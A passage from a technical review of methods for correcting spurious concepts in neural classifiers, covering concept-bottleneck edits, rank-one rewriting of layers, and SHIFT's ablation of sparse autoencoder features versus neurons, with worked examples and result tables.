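The data also differed. In the 2022 scenarios, only one of the five classes had a spurious concept, such as a dog in every training photograph of a bed. In Waterbirds, the background predicts both classes, and the original bottleneck relied on it so heavily that it classified only a quarter of its worst group correctly. Removing the background from such a model leaves it much less to classify with than removing "dog" from one class does.

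Users in the 2022 study deleted a concept from one class, whereas CBDebug's users deleted it from the whole task. In a task with two classes, deleting a concept from the whole task removes both the evidence for one class and the evidence against the other. It also prevents CBDebug from handling a concept that is spurious for one class but relevant to another, which its developers list as a limitation.

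Another reason, Enouen and Galhotra suggest, is that the bottleneck used so few concepts that it had left out useful ones and relied on the background instead. PIP-Net had many other concepts to use, which would explain why removal didn't hurt it. The large variation fits this explanation, since a model with few concepts can keep working after some deletions and fail after others. The two students who judged the same bottleneck on Waterbirds also agreed only 51.4% of the time on average, compared with 97.9% for PIP-Net, so different sessions removed different concepts.

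Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. However, Midavaine and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they repeated the 2022 user study, so the choice of dataset is unlikely to be the main reason. It seems to matter more how much usable evidence remains after the deletion and whether the weights adapt.

### Approximating the retraining

Retraining a post-hoc bottleneck takes little compute because only the final layer changes. An ordinary concept bottleneck also has to relearn how to score the remaining concepts, which can take hours. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the result of this retraining using influence functions, which calculate how a trained model's weights would change if its training data changed slightly.

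When training has finished, the loss is at a minimum, so its gradient is zero. Deleting a concept changes the loss, and at the old weights the new loss usually has a slope. The update makes a single step towards the new minimum:

new weights = old weights − (inverse of the curvature) × (gradient of the new loss at the old weights)

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and the loss is (θ − 2)² + (θ − 6)². The minimum is at θ = 4. If an edit deletes the second term, the slope at 4 is 4 and the curvature is 2, so the new weight is 4 − 4/2 = 2, which is the exact minimum of the remaining loss. A network's curvature is a huge matrix and its loss isn't a parabola, so the step only approximates the new minimum. Hu and colleagues also approximate the matrix itself, which makes the calculation faster and more stable.

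They apply the step twice, first to the part that scores the concepts and then to the final layer, which has to adapt to the new scores. Deleting a concept reduces the number of weights, but the formula requires the same number before and after, so they hold the deleted concept's weights at zero during the calculation and discard them at the end.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) extended the method and reported updated figures in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*. The table compares it with full retraining after randomly chosen concepts are deleted.

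| | F1, full retraining | F1, approximate update | Minutes, full retraining | Minutes, approximate update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays | 0.8448 | 0.8411 | 258.84 | 2.29 |
| Birds | 0.7811 | 0.7794 | 87.21 | 0.51 |
| Skin lesions | 0.7697 | 0.7609 | 36.11 | 0.30 |

The update took less than 1% of the time needed for full retraining and lowered F1 by less than 0.01. (The text of the earlier paper gives the time as 22–30% of retraining, but its results also show about 1%.) To test whether errors build up when a user edits the same model repeatedly, Lin and colleagues introduced errors into the bird concepts and removed them in ten rounds, each time starting from the previous approximate model. The gap to full retraining stayed about the same throughout.

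The method can also estimate how much a concept influences the model before a user deletes it. On the bird dataset, deleting the ten concepts with the greatest estimated influence lowered the F1 score by more than 0.025, while deleting the ten with the least changed it by less than 0.005. A user could check these estimates to avoid deleting a concept the model depends on heavily.

These experiments measure how closely the update matches retraining, not whether it removes a spurious concept. The researchers chose the deleted concepts at random and used test data similar to the training data. The update also aims to reproduce ordinary retraining on the remaining concepts, with no weighting or altered images. An accurate update would take a hundredth of the time, but it would still replace "lake" with "water" if ordinary retraining did.

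## Changing how a network treats a concept instead of deleting it

Deleting a concept can leave a network without enough evidence to answer, as happened to several bottleneck models. An alternative is to keep the concept and change how the network uses it. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) changed an image classifier so that it treats snow on the ground as road. Its later layers then get roughly the same evidence from a car on a snowy road as from a car on a dry one.

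### Rewriting one entry in a layer

Bau, Liu and colleagues introduced this technique in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020). They used it on networks that generate images, for example to turn the tops of church towers into treetops. They treated a layer as a lookup table. At each position in an image, the layer receives a vector of activations *k*, called the key, and multiplies it by its weights *W* to produce a value, *v* = *Wk*.

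To make snow count as road, the user takes a photograph of a vehicle on a road and makes a copy in which snow covers the road. The key *k*\* is what enters the layer at the snowy positions in the copy. The value *v*\* is what leaves the layer at the same positions in the original. The new weights *W*′ have to satisfy

*W*′*k*\* = *v*\*

Many sets of weights would do this, so Bau and colleagues choose the one that least disturbs the layer's other outputs. If *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the keys from ordinary images, they minimise the sum of ‖*W*′*k*ᵢ − *Wk*ᵢ‖². The solution is

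*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

*C* is the sum of all the products *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ, which records how often the layer's inputs are active and which are active together. Λ is a vector that sets how far each output moves. For a layer that does nothing but multiply by *W*, it is

Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The update has rank one, meaning that each row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, *C*⁻¹*k*\*.

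Suppose a layer has one input for flat ground and one for snow. The ordinary images give 100 keys of (1, 0), for flat ground alone, and one key of (0, 1), for snow alone, so *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A snowy road has the key *k*\* = (1, 1), so *C*⁻¹*k*\* = (0.01, 1) and *k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\* = 1.01.

| Key | Share of the requested change in output |
|---|---|
| Snowy road (1, 1) | 100% |
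| Flat ground alone (1, 0) | 0.01/1.01 = 1% |
| Snow alone (0, 1) | 1/1.01 = 99% |

The edit puts almost all of the change on the snow input because few other keys use it. It doesn't change any other layer's weights, or this layer's output for any key whose product with *C*⁻¹*k*\* is zero. Other outputs change as little as possible in total, but the output for a rare key can still change a lot. The change to snow alone is useful if the snow is on another kind of road, but it could do harm on a ski slope.

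Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Santurkar and colleagues find Λ by gradient descent while keeping the change in the same direction. When the snow covers several positions, they use the main direction that the keys share. An edit takes a little over a minute and doesn't use class labels. But computing *C* requires a large set of ordinary images, and they used the whole test set. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applies the same update to facts stored in a language model.

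### Vehicles in snow and the word "iPod"

For the snow test, Santurkar and colleagues edited VGG16, an image network trained on ImageNet, using one picture of a police van in which they had covered the road with snow texture. They then collected real photographs of seven other classes in snow, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. They found about 20 for each class except traffic lights, which had nine.

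They compared the edit with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same picture. Local fine-tuning trains one layer, and global fine-tuning also trains all the layers after it. The edit reduced errors in several classes other than the picture's own, and neither kind of fine-tuning helped. However, each class had only 20 photographs, so a single photograph changes a class's error rate by five percentage points.

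The edit only slightly reduced accuracy on other pictures with snow in them. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications.

The second test used a weakness of CLIP, which may classify a teapot as an iPod if someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects with such a label, then edited the network to treat the word as a blank surface. Editing with a single example corrected all the errors, whether the example was a photograph of a labelled teapot or an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word typed onto it.

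Local fine-tuning corrected only some of the errors. Global fine-tuning corrected most of them with the right settings, but the network then associated the word "iPod" with teapots and became worse at recognising real iPods. The edit avoided these side effects, probably because it didn't train the network to classify the picture as a teapot. The test covered only one word, so it doesn't show whether the edit would prevent errors caused by labels with other words.

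Both tests are small, so Santurkar and colleagues also generated a larger set automatically. One program located a concept such as "wheel" or "road" in existing photographs, and another gave it a new texture, such as wood, graffiti or snow. They edited the network with a few examples from one class and measured

errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

on other classes. If a network misclassified 50 altered pictures before the edit and 40 afterwards, the result would be 20%. With three examples, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning worked on the class that supplied the examples but usually caused more errors than it corrected in the others.

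The edit worked much worse without the rank-one restriction, probably because the network could then overfit to the few examples. Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and training settings for each concept using 30% of the altered pictures, which a user with only one example wouldn't have. (For the snow and iPod tests, they reused settings that had worked well here.) They also left out cases in which the concept was essential to the class, such as "dog" for "poodle".

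### Choosing which layer to edit

Santurkar and colleagues edited the last suitable layer in both real tests, because later layers had generally worked better. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer depends on the dataset and the fault. Their method chooses the layer automatically, using a corrupted image, such as one with a logo pasted on, and a clean version of it.

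It first moves gradually from the corrupted image to the clean one. It then credits each activation with the amount that activation changes, multiplied by its average effect on the prediction along the way. The credits in each layer add up to the difference between the predictions for the two images. If that difference is 6, one layer's credits might be 3 and 3, and another's 10 and −4.

Because the totals are always equal, they can't be used to choose which layer to edit. Instead, the method combines each layer's credits with its edit direction *C*⁻¹*k*\* and picks the layer where the result has the greatest overall size. If the edit directions are equally long, it picks the second layer, because √(10² + 4²) ≈ 10.8 is larger than √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2. This size estimates how quickly a small edit to the layer would bring the two predictions together.

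After editing the chosen layer, the program measures the remaining difference and chooses a layer again. It stops when the difference is small enough. It also stops if overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit, and in that case it discards the last edit.

Yang and colleagues checked the method's choice of layer by editing each layer separately and ranking the results. The method had picked the best layer in four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34 networks and one of two EfficientNet-B4 networks. In all 12 networks, the best layer was among the method's top five.

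Their main test of spurious concepts used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They pasted a logo onto half the training images of one class, so the network learned to use the logo. The table gives accuracy on all test images, and on the affected class without and with the logo. P-ClArC is an earlier method that projects the unwanted signal out of the activations.

| | Pairs or cleaned images used | All classes | Affected class, no logo | Affected class, with logo |
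|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 94.00% | 94.42% | 100.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 93.47% | 88.97% | 99.62% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 88.29% | 16.89% | 17.12% |
| Rewriting, last layer | 1 | 93.19% | 96.65% | 98.88% |
| Rewriting, chosen layers | 1 | 92.93% | 94.29% | 96.15% |
| Rewriting, chosen layers | 20 | 93.99% | 94.30% | 94.42% |

With 20 pairs, rewriting reduced the logo's effect from 5.58 points to 0.12 and kept the accuracy on clean images. P-ClArC reduced the effect almost as far, but the network could then hardly recognise the class. This comparison is the clearest evidence here that replacing a concept can work better than deleting it. Choosing the layer mattered less. With one pair, it left an effect of 1.86 points instead of 2.23.

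Yang and colleagues also compared rewriting with neuron pruning on networks that an attacker had trained to give a particular wrong answer whenever the logo appeared. On CIFAR-10, the attack originally succeeded 99.94% of the time. A pruning method that used 20 cleaned images reduced the success rate to 12.19%, but overall accuracy fell from 93.67% to 89.70%. Rewriting with 20 pairs reduced the success rate to 0.26% and left accuracy at 93.61%.

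The results on natural images are more modest. In a set of skin photographs, some harmless lesions had coloured patches next to them, and the researchers made clean versions of ten of these photographs by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. After editing, the network's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 62.5% on images with patches and from 61.5% to 61.0% on images without them. The network had mostly stopped using the patches, but it was no better at recognising the lesions.

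On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.90% to 69.18% with ten pairs. Rewriting only the last layer reached 66.84%, so about a third of the gain came from the choice of layer. Yang and colleagues' best result is far below the accuracy of about 85% that Sagawa and colleagues achieved with background labels. But Sagawa and colleagues' method reached only 63.60% in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so Yang and colleagues' training setup may explain part of the difference.

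### Moving weight from one class to another

A concept bottleneck allows a simpler edit because its final layer has a separate weight for each pair of concept and class. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues built such a model for ImageNet's 1,000 classes in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). They used the language model GPT-3 to generate the concepts and CLIP to compute the scores for training, so nobody had to label images with concepts.

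The user starts from a wrong prediction and picks a concept that is active in the image and should favour the right class over the wrong one. The edit adds Δ*w* to the concept's weight for the right class and subtracts Δ*w* from its weight for the wrong class:

Δ*w* = (*a* + *b*) / (2*s*)

where *a* is the wrong class's lead, *b* is the lead that the user wants the right class to have, and *s* is the concept's score. If the wrong class leads by 1, the desired lead is 0.5 and the concept scores 3, Δ*w* is 1.5/6 = 0.25. The right class then gains 0.75 and the wrong one loses 0.75, which turns a deficit of 1 into a lead of 0.5.

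In one case, the model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. The five most active concepts for the image included "a laundry basket", "a fishing net" and "made of rope or string". Oikarinen and colleagues found that hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets, so they moved weight on "made of rope or string" from shopping baskets to hampers. This corrected the prediction for that image, and on other images it corrected more predictions than it made wrong.

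Together, five such edits fixed 38 predictions on the validation images and broke 17. Accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02% overall, and by 4.2 points on the ten classes involved. That is a useful gain from changing ten of the layer's 4.5 million weights. But these were the beneficial edits from a quick search, and the researchers report their effect on the validation set, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

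### When to alter a concept, and what the user has to know

Deleting a concept makes sense if no class should use it and the network has enough other evidence. If the concept is valid for some classes, altering it preserves the evidence it provides. "Made of rope or string" is relevant to both hampers and shopping baskets, and the model only needed to change how much the concept counted toward each. Deleting the concept from one class would keep it for the other, but it would remove the concept's influence on the first class entirely instead of reducing it slightly.

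Changing a concept is also safer than deleting it when later layers depend on some signal in its place. For example, if a network has learned to use the road under a car to recognize it, the network may do better on a car in snow if it treats the snow as road than if it ignores the ground.

Rewriting a rule requires the user to know more, however. FIND's and CRAYON's crowd workers only had to judge what a neuron responded to or whether a patch was relevant. To rewrite a rule, the user has to choose a replacement, produce a matching pair of images and consider how the change will affect every class. Santurkar and colleagues warn that treating snow as road would be a mistake if snow is the only way to recognise some classes.

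Before changing a weight, the user needs to find out what caused the error. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish four causes: a wrong or ambiguous label, a missing concept, a wrong concept score and a wrong final weight. Moving weight between classes is meant only for the last. They also say that an edit's effect on other images is hard to predict, so the user should check each edit on validation data. Without this check, users could easily repeat the mistake that Wu, Weld and Heer observed, fixing the error in front of them and overlooking the rest.

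These edits still take fewer resources than most alternatives. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, 2024) points out that retraining and fine-tuning need the training data and often take too many resources for large models. To reduce the human work, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2024) uses a large vision-language model to guide changes to the final weights.

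## Neurons and learned features on the same task: SHIFT

Most of the studies so far edited either neurons or concepts, on different networks and tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show which is better to edit. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues set out to edit both in the same classifier. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), first finds the parts of a language model, either neurons or sparse autoencoder features, that most affect a classifier's answers. A person then judges whether each part is relevant to the task and ablates the irrelevant ones.

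### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

At each position in a text, a layer of the model produces a vector of activations *x*. The autoencoder rewrites it as

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + ε

Here *v*ᵢ is the direction of a feature and *f*ᵢ is its activation, which is usually zero. *b* is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training minimises

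loss = size of ε + λ × (sum of all *f*ᵢ)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most activations to zero.

The main test used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters whose layers pass on vectors of 512 numbers. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each of several points in every layer. Each autoencoder learned 32,768 features from about two billion words and word pieces of general text.

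Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and its autoencoder has learned a "she" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a "nursing" feature with direction (1, 0). In a biography of a female nurse, "she" activates at 5 and "nursing" at 2, the constant is zero, and the error is (0.1, −0.2). The layer's activations are then (5.1, 3.8). Setting the "she" feature to zero leaves (2.1, −0.2), which is the "nursing" feature's contribution plus the error. Setting the first neuron to zero instead leaves (0, 3.8), which removes all the evidence of nursing and keeps most of the signal from "she".

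The error stays in the network after the edit, along with any information about gender it contains. In Pythia-70M, errors made up roughly 1–15% of the variation in the activations.

### Estimating which features matter

A feature's indirect effect is the change in some measure of the output when the researcher changes that feature and lets the later layers respond. SHIFT measures the classifier's loss on the correct label, *m* = −log(probability of the correct label), and sets the feature's activation *a* to zero:

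indirect effect = *m*(with *a* = 0) − *m*(with *a* unchanged)

A positive result means that the feature was helping the classifier, because the loss rises without it. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of several hundred thousand features. The researchers therefore use a linear approximation, which multiplies the slope of *m* by the size of the change:

indirect effect ≈ (∂*m*/∂*a*) × (0 − *a*)

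A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for many features at once, but the estimate can be far off if the loss doesn't change in a straight line. Suppose the loss is *m* = (*a* − 2)² and the feature's activation *a* is 2. Setting the activation to zero raises the loss from 0 to 4, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 2 is zero. Marks and colleagues found that the simple formula underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the network, so they average the slope over ten evenly spaced points between zero and the actual activation. In this example, that gives an estimated effect of 4.4.

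They add up each feature's effects over all the positions in a text, average over the texts, and keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold in either direction. These features and the connections between them form the circuit. Both valid and spurious features lower the loss if they predict the training labels, so the calculation can't separate them and a person has to.

### Trained only on male professors and female nurses

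The researchers took biographies from Bias in Bios, the same source FIND had used, but made the task harder. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Methods that give more weight to exceptions, such as CBDebug, cannot help here because the training set has none.

The classifier was a single linear layer that read activations from the second-to-last layer of a frozen Pythia-70M, averaged over the whole biography. The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant, including one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

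They set the 55 features to zero and then, as an optional last step, retrained the linear layer on the same biased biographies. They repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, where they judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column below shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal.

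| | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
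| Classifier limited to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The first two figures for the original Pythia classifier imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the time on female professors and male nurses. In the worst group, SHIFT with retraining came within three points of the oracle, the classifier trained on balanced data.

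Retraining did not restore the classifier's reliance on gender, although the training data still rewarded using it. As in FIND, the ablated parts stayed at zero and only the final layer could change. Retraining was essential on Gemma because ablation alone removed the reliance on gender but left the classifier much worse than the oracle at recognising professions.

The control with random features is weaker than it looks, because most of a model's features have little to do with biographies and ablating 55 of them at random changes almost nothing. A stricter control would choose 55 at random from the 67 features in the circuit. On average, that choice would include 45 of the 55 that the researchers removed. On Gemma, a random choice of 43 from the 46 in the circuit would include at least 40 of the 43 they removed. Ranking features by indirect effect therefore did much of the selection, and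 the researchers mainly contributed by deciding which features to keep.

The researchers also judged the features on their own, knowing that gender was the spurious concept. They present SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing in advance what they are, but testing this claim would require judges who didn't know which concept was spurious.

A simpler concept method that needs no autoencoder also did well. The researchers chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and trained a classifier that could use only a biography's similarity to each keyword. On Gemma, its accuracy in the worst group was 86.7%. The user must list what is relevant, which is easy for nurses and professors but could be hard for other tasks.

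### How fair the comparison with neurons is

Marks and colleagues planned to judge neurons the same way as features but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words in sentences with capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether this neuron was more related to gender or to profession. The experiment therefore has no result for neurons chosen by a person.

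The 41.5% in the table comes from an automatic method that used labelled biographies from all four groups to find the 55 neurons most responsible for gender-based answers. SHIFT's user had no such labels. Despite this advantage, the neuron method did much worse than SHIFT. The researchers' explanation is that the neurons most involved in recognising gender also help to recognise the profession. FIND's annotators had met the same problem with neurons that mixed gender and occupation.

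The fairest comparison in the table is between the neurons and the features that the researchers chose using the same labels. On Pythia, these features reached 62.9% accuracy in the worst group, 21 points above the neurons, whereas SHIFT was 35 points above them. On Gemma, the gap between these features and the neurons was 51 points, and ablating neurons lowered accuracy in the worst group.

Even these two results differ in more than the type of target. The researchers set features to zero but replaced neurons with their average activation. This probably didn't put neuron ablation at a disadvantage, because a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero and using the average disturbs the linear layer less. But ablating only 55 neurons may have, since no choice of 55 can remove gender if it is spread over hundreds. The researchers also report no retraining after neuron ablation, although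 retraining added 13 points to SHIFT's worst-group accuracy on Pythia and 43 on Gemma.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) describe searching over numbers of neurons from 1 to 200. This would help settle whether 55 was too few, but all three accuracies they report for neurons are identical to the original ones. Either 55 happened to be the best number or they reused the earlier results.

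The comparison also depends on how a neuron is defined. Marks and colleagues count every coordinate of the vectors that a layer passes on, whether or not it comes directly from a nonlinear step. Without such a step, training does little to give each coordinate a separate meaning. FIND's neurons, by contrast, were phrase-detecting filters in a small network trained for the task. The SHIFT experiment therefore tested neurons that were probably among the hardest to interpret. Later research has found many neurons of other kinds interpretable.

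People found the features easier to understand than the neurons. Machine learning researchers from an online community rated how interpretable each neuron or feature was, from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings. Its last two rows cover the 30 neurons and 30 features with the largest effects on each task.

| | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most important for a grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
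| Most important for the biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The features that mattered most for the biographies were also the easiest to interpret, which helps SHIFT because it shows people only those features. The neurons that mattered most were hardly easier to interpret than random ones. But the raters had a particular interest in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues note that a random sample of people would probably give more varied answers.

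### How many neurons and features a behaviour takes

The researchers also counted how many neurons and features they needed to explain how the models match verbs to subjects. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model has to continue with "does" instead of "do", even though "managers" is closer. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right verb when they kept only a chosen set of parts and replaced everything else with its average:

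faithfulness = (preference with the set − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing)

Suppose the full model scores 5, a model with every part replaced by its average scores 1, and the chosen set scores 3. Faithfulness is then (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so the set explains half of the behaviour.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features needed to explain more than half | about 100 | about 500 |
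| Neurons needed to explain half | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

Ablating a few features was also enough to stop the models from choosing the right verb, while getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. If gender is spread over neurons in the same way, a person would have to judge far more neurons than the 67 features in the biography circuit, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

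These counts favour features in that the feature sets include some of the autoencoders' errors, and each error counts as one part although it is a whole vector. When the researchers left out the errors in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, the features explained much less. Leaving out only the errors elsewhere had a smaller effect. The ablation result is stronger evidence because it held even when all the errors stayed in place.

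### A task that deleting pronouns can solve

SHIFT's success on the biographies depended heavily on features that stand for single words. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the test with features from different parts of Pythia-70M. Accuracy on professions rose from 59% to 88% when they ablated features at every location, and to 86% when they ablated only those in the embedding, which represents each word before the model processes its context.

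*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also reports worst-group figures. Only ten of the 55 features that the original researchers removed were in the embedding.

| | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 in the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted from the training data, no ablation | 93.7% | 89.2% |

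For the last row, the researchers deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a linear classifier on an early layer. The result matches SHIFT with retraining, and the method requires neither an autoencoder nor anyone to inspect the model. Accuracy was lower (86.5%) when the classifier used the same layer as in the original experiment. With a different language model, even a classifier that used only the embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletion.

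This seems to conflict with De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that deleting such words left most of the gender bias in place, but they classified 28 occupations and measured bias differently. Telling nurses from professors is much easier, since words like "patient" and "university" are nearly enough to identify the occupation once the pronouns are gone.

The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too simple to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. It proposes tests in which the spurious concept isn't tied to particular words, such as removing a preference for flattery from a model that rates answers. The task's simplicity also limits the comparison with neurons. An autoencoder on the embedding can easily learn a feature for "she", while the model stores each word as a pattern over all 512 coordinates. Features may therefore do better on this task largely because they let a user delete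 individual words, which would be easier to do in the text itself.

### Replacing the person with a program

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for comparing autoencoders. Their program trains a linear classifier on biased data and ranks the features of the layer it reads by

attribution = (*v* · *P*) × (average activation in one class − average activation in the other)

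where *v* is the feature's direction and *P* is the classifier's list of weights. If *v* · *P* is 0.5 and the feature's average activation is 3 for nurses and 1 for professors, its attribution is 1. The program takes the features with the largest attributions, and a language model replaces the person who decides which are irrelevant. A faster version skips this step and ranks features by their attribution to a second classifier trained to predict gender, which requires gender labels. After ablation, the benchmark calculates

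score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

On this scale, the original SHIFT result without retraining would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the neuron result would be 0.44.

The type of autoencoder made a large difference. The original experiment used 16 autoencoders in different parts of the model and reached 88% when Karvonen and colleagues repeated it. A single TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, reached 90%. It operated on the layer that the classifier reads. Gender can therefore be separated from profession there as well as in the embedding, even if most of the gender information originally came from pronouns.

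The size of the bias depends on how researchers train the classifier. On Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues' classifier relied mainly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues' classifiers relied mainly on profession, even though gender predicted the label equally well. Karvonen's team therefore reversed the test on that model, ablating features for profession and measuring whether gender classification improved. With a large batch size (many examples per training step), gender accuracy on Gemma was below 55%, which left almost no bias to remove.

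### When the autoencoder lacks the right features

A person can ablate only the features that the autoencoder has learned. To test how much this matters, Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to find similar passages in a large text collection and trained the autoencoders further on those passages. They then cut the original autoencoders to an eighth of their size to see what happens when features are missing.

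| Worst-group accuracy | Ablation only | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoders | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised autoencoders | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Original, cut to an eighth | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut to an eighth, then specialised | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The gain from 76.0% to 88.5% is not a like-for-like comparison. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels to choose the features for their specialised autoencoders, and tried between 1 and 200 features to find the best number. The 76.0% matches the original result, in which people chose the features without such labels. After retraining, the gain almost disappeared.

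The smaller autoencoders had too few features, so ablation removed only part of the reliance on gender, and retraining hardly helped. Specialising these autoencoders made up almost all of the shortfall, so someone editing a model may not need a very large autoencoder if they have some text from the right subject.

Having more features doesn't guarantee a better edit, because some may be near copies of each other. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight autoencoders in two ways. In bagging, all eight learn from the same activations but start from different random weights. In boosting, each one learns to reconstruct the error left by those before it. The researchers compared both methods with a single autoencoder that had as many features as the eight together. In each case, they ablated the 20 features most related to gender. The table gives scores on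 the automatic benchmark.

| | One large autoencoder | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect or journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon or psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney or teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Boosting had the best average for every pair, but even at its highest score, ablation closed less than 7% of the gap to a classifier trained on balanced data. If the gap were 31 points, as in the original experiment, the gain would be about two points. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did badly because it produced more than 20 similar features for gender, so ablating 20 left others in place. The same redundancy made neurons hard to remove in FIND's BiLSTMs. All three methods probably also scored low because the autoencoders were of a type that Karvonen and colleagues had found less effective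 than TopK, and had much less training.

Ablating features can also work in a larger model and on other kinds of bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. For race and gender stereotypes about professions, choosing features by their effect on the output worked better than choosing them by correlation, and the model could still recognise names accurately. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

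## Whether single neurons are readable enough to edit

The standard objection to neuron pruning is that neurons are hard to interpret, as Marks and colleagues' failure to do so illustrates, and that removing a polysemantic neuron to get rid of one response also removes its other responses. A person may therefore understand a neuron perfectly and still do damage by removing it. Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns whether people can interpret neurons, and much less concerns what happens when they remove them.

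### Two concepts on two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "grass" along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "beak" along (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are perpendicular, so later layers can measure each concept without interference. An editor notices that neuron 1 is positive on pictures of grass and prunes it. The table gives the grass score, then the beak score.

| Picture | Activations | Unedited | Neuron 1 pruned | Only positive values of neuron 1 removed |
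|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass only | (0.8, 0.6) | 1, 0 | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.36, 0.48 |
| Beak only | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0, 1 | 0.48, 0.64 | 0, 1 |
| Both | (0.2, 1.4) | 1, 1 | 0.84, 1.12 | 0.84, 1.12 |

Pruning leaves 36% of the grass score in the first picture and removes 36% of the beak score in the second. It also gives each of these pictures a false score for the concept it lacks. In the third picture, the two concepts nearly cancel out in neuron 1, so pruning it hardly changes anything. This is a problem for someone correcting a bird classifier, because they mainly care about birds on grass.

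Pruning neuron 1 removes a fraction cos²θ of the grass score and sin²θ of the beak score, where θ is the angle between the grass direction and neuron 1. At 0° it removes all of the grass score and none of the beak score, and at 45° it removes half of each. The angle here is about 37°.

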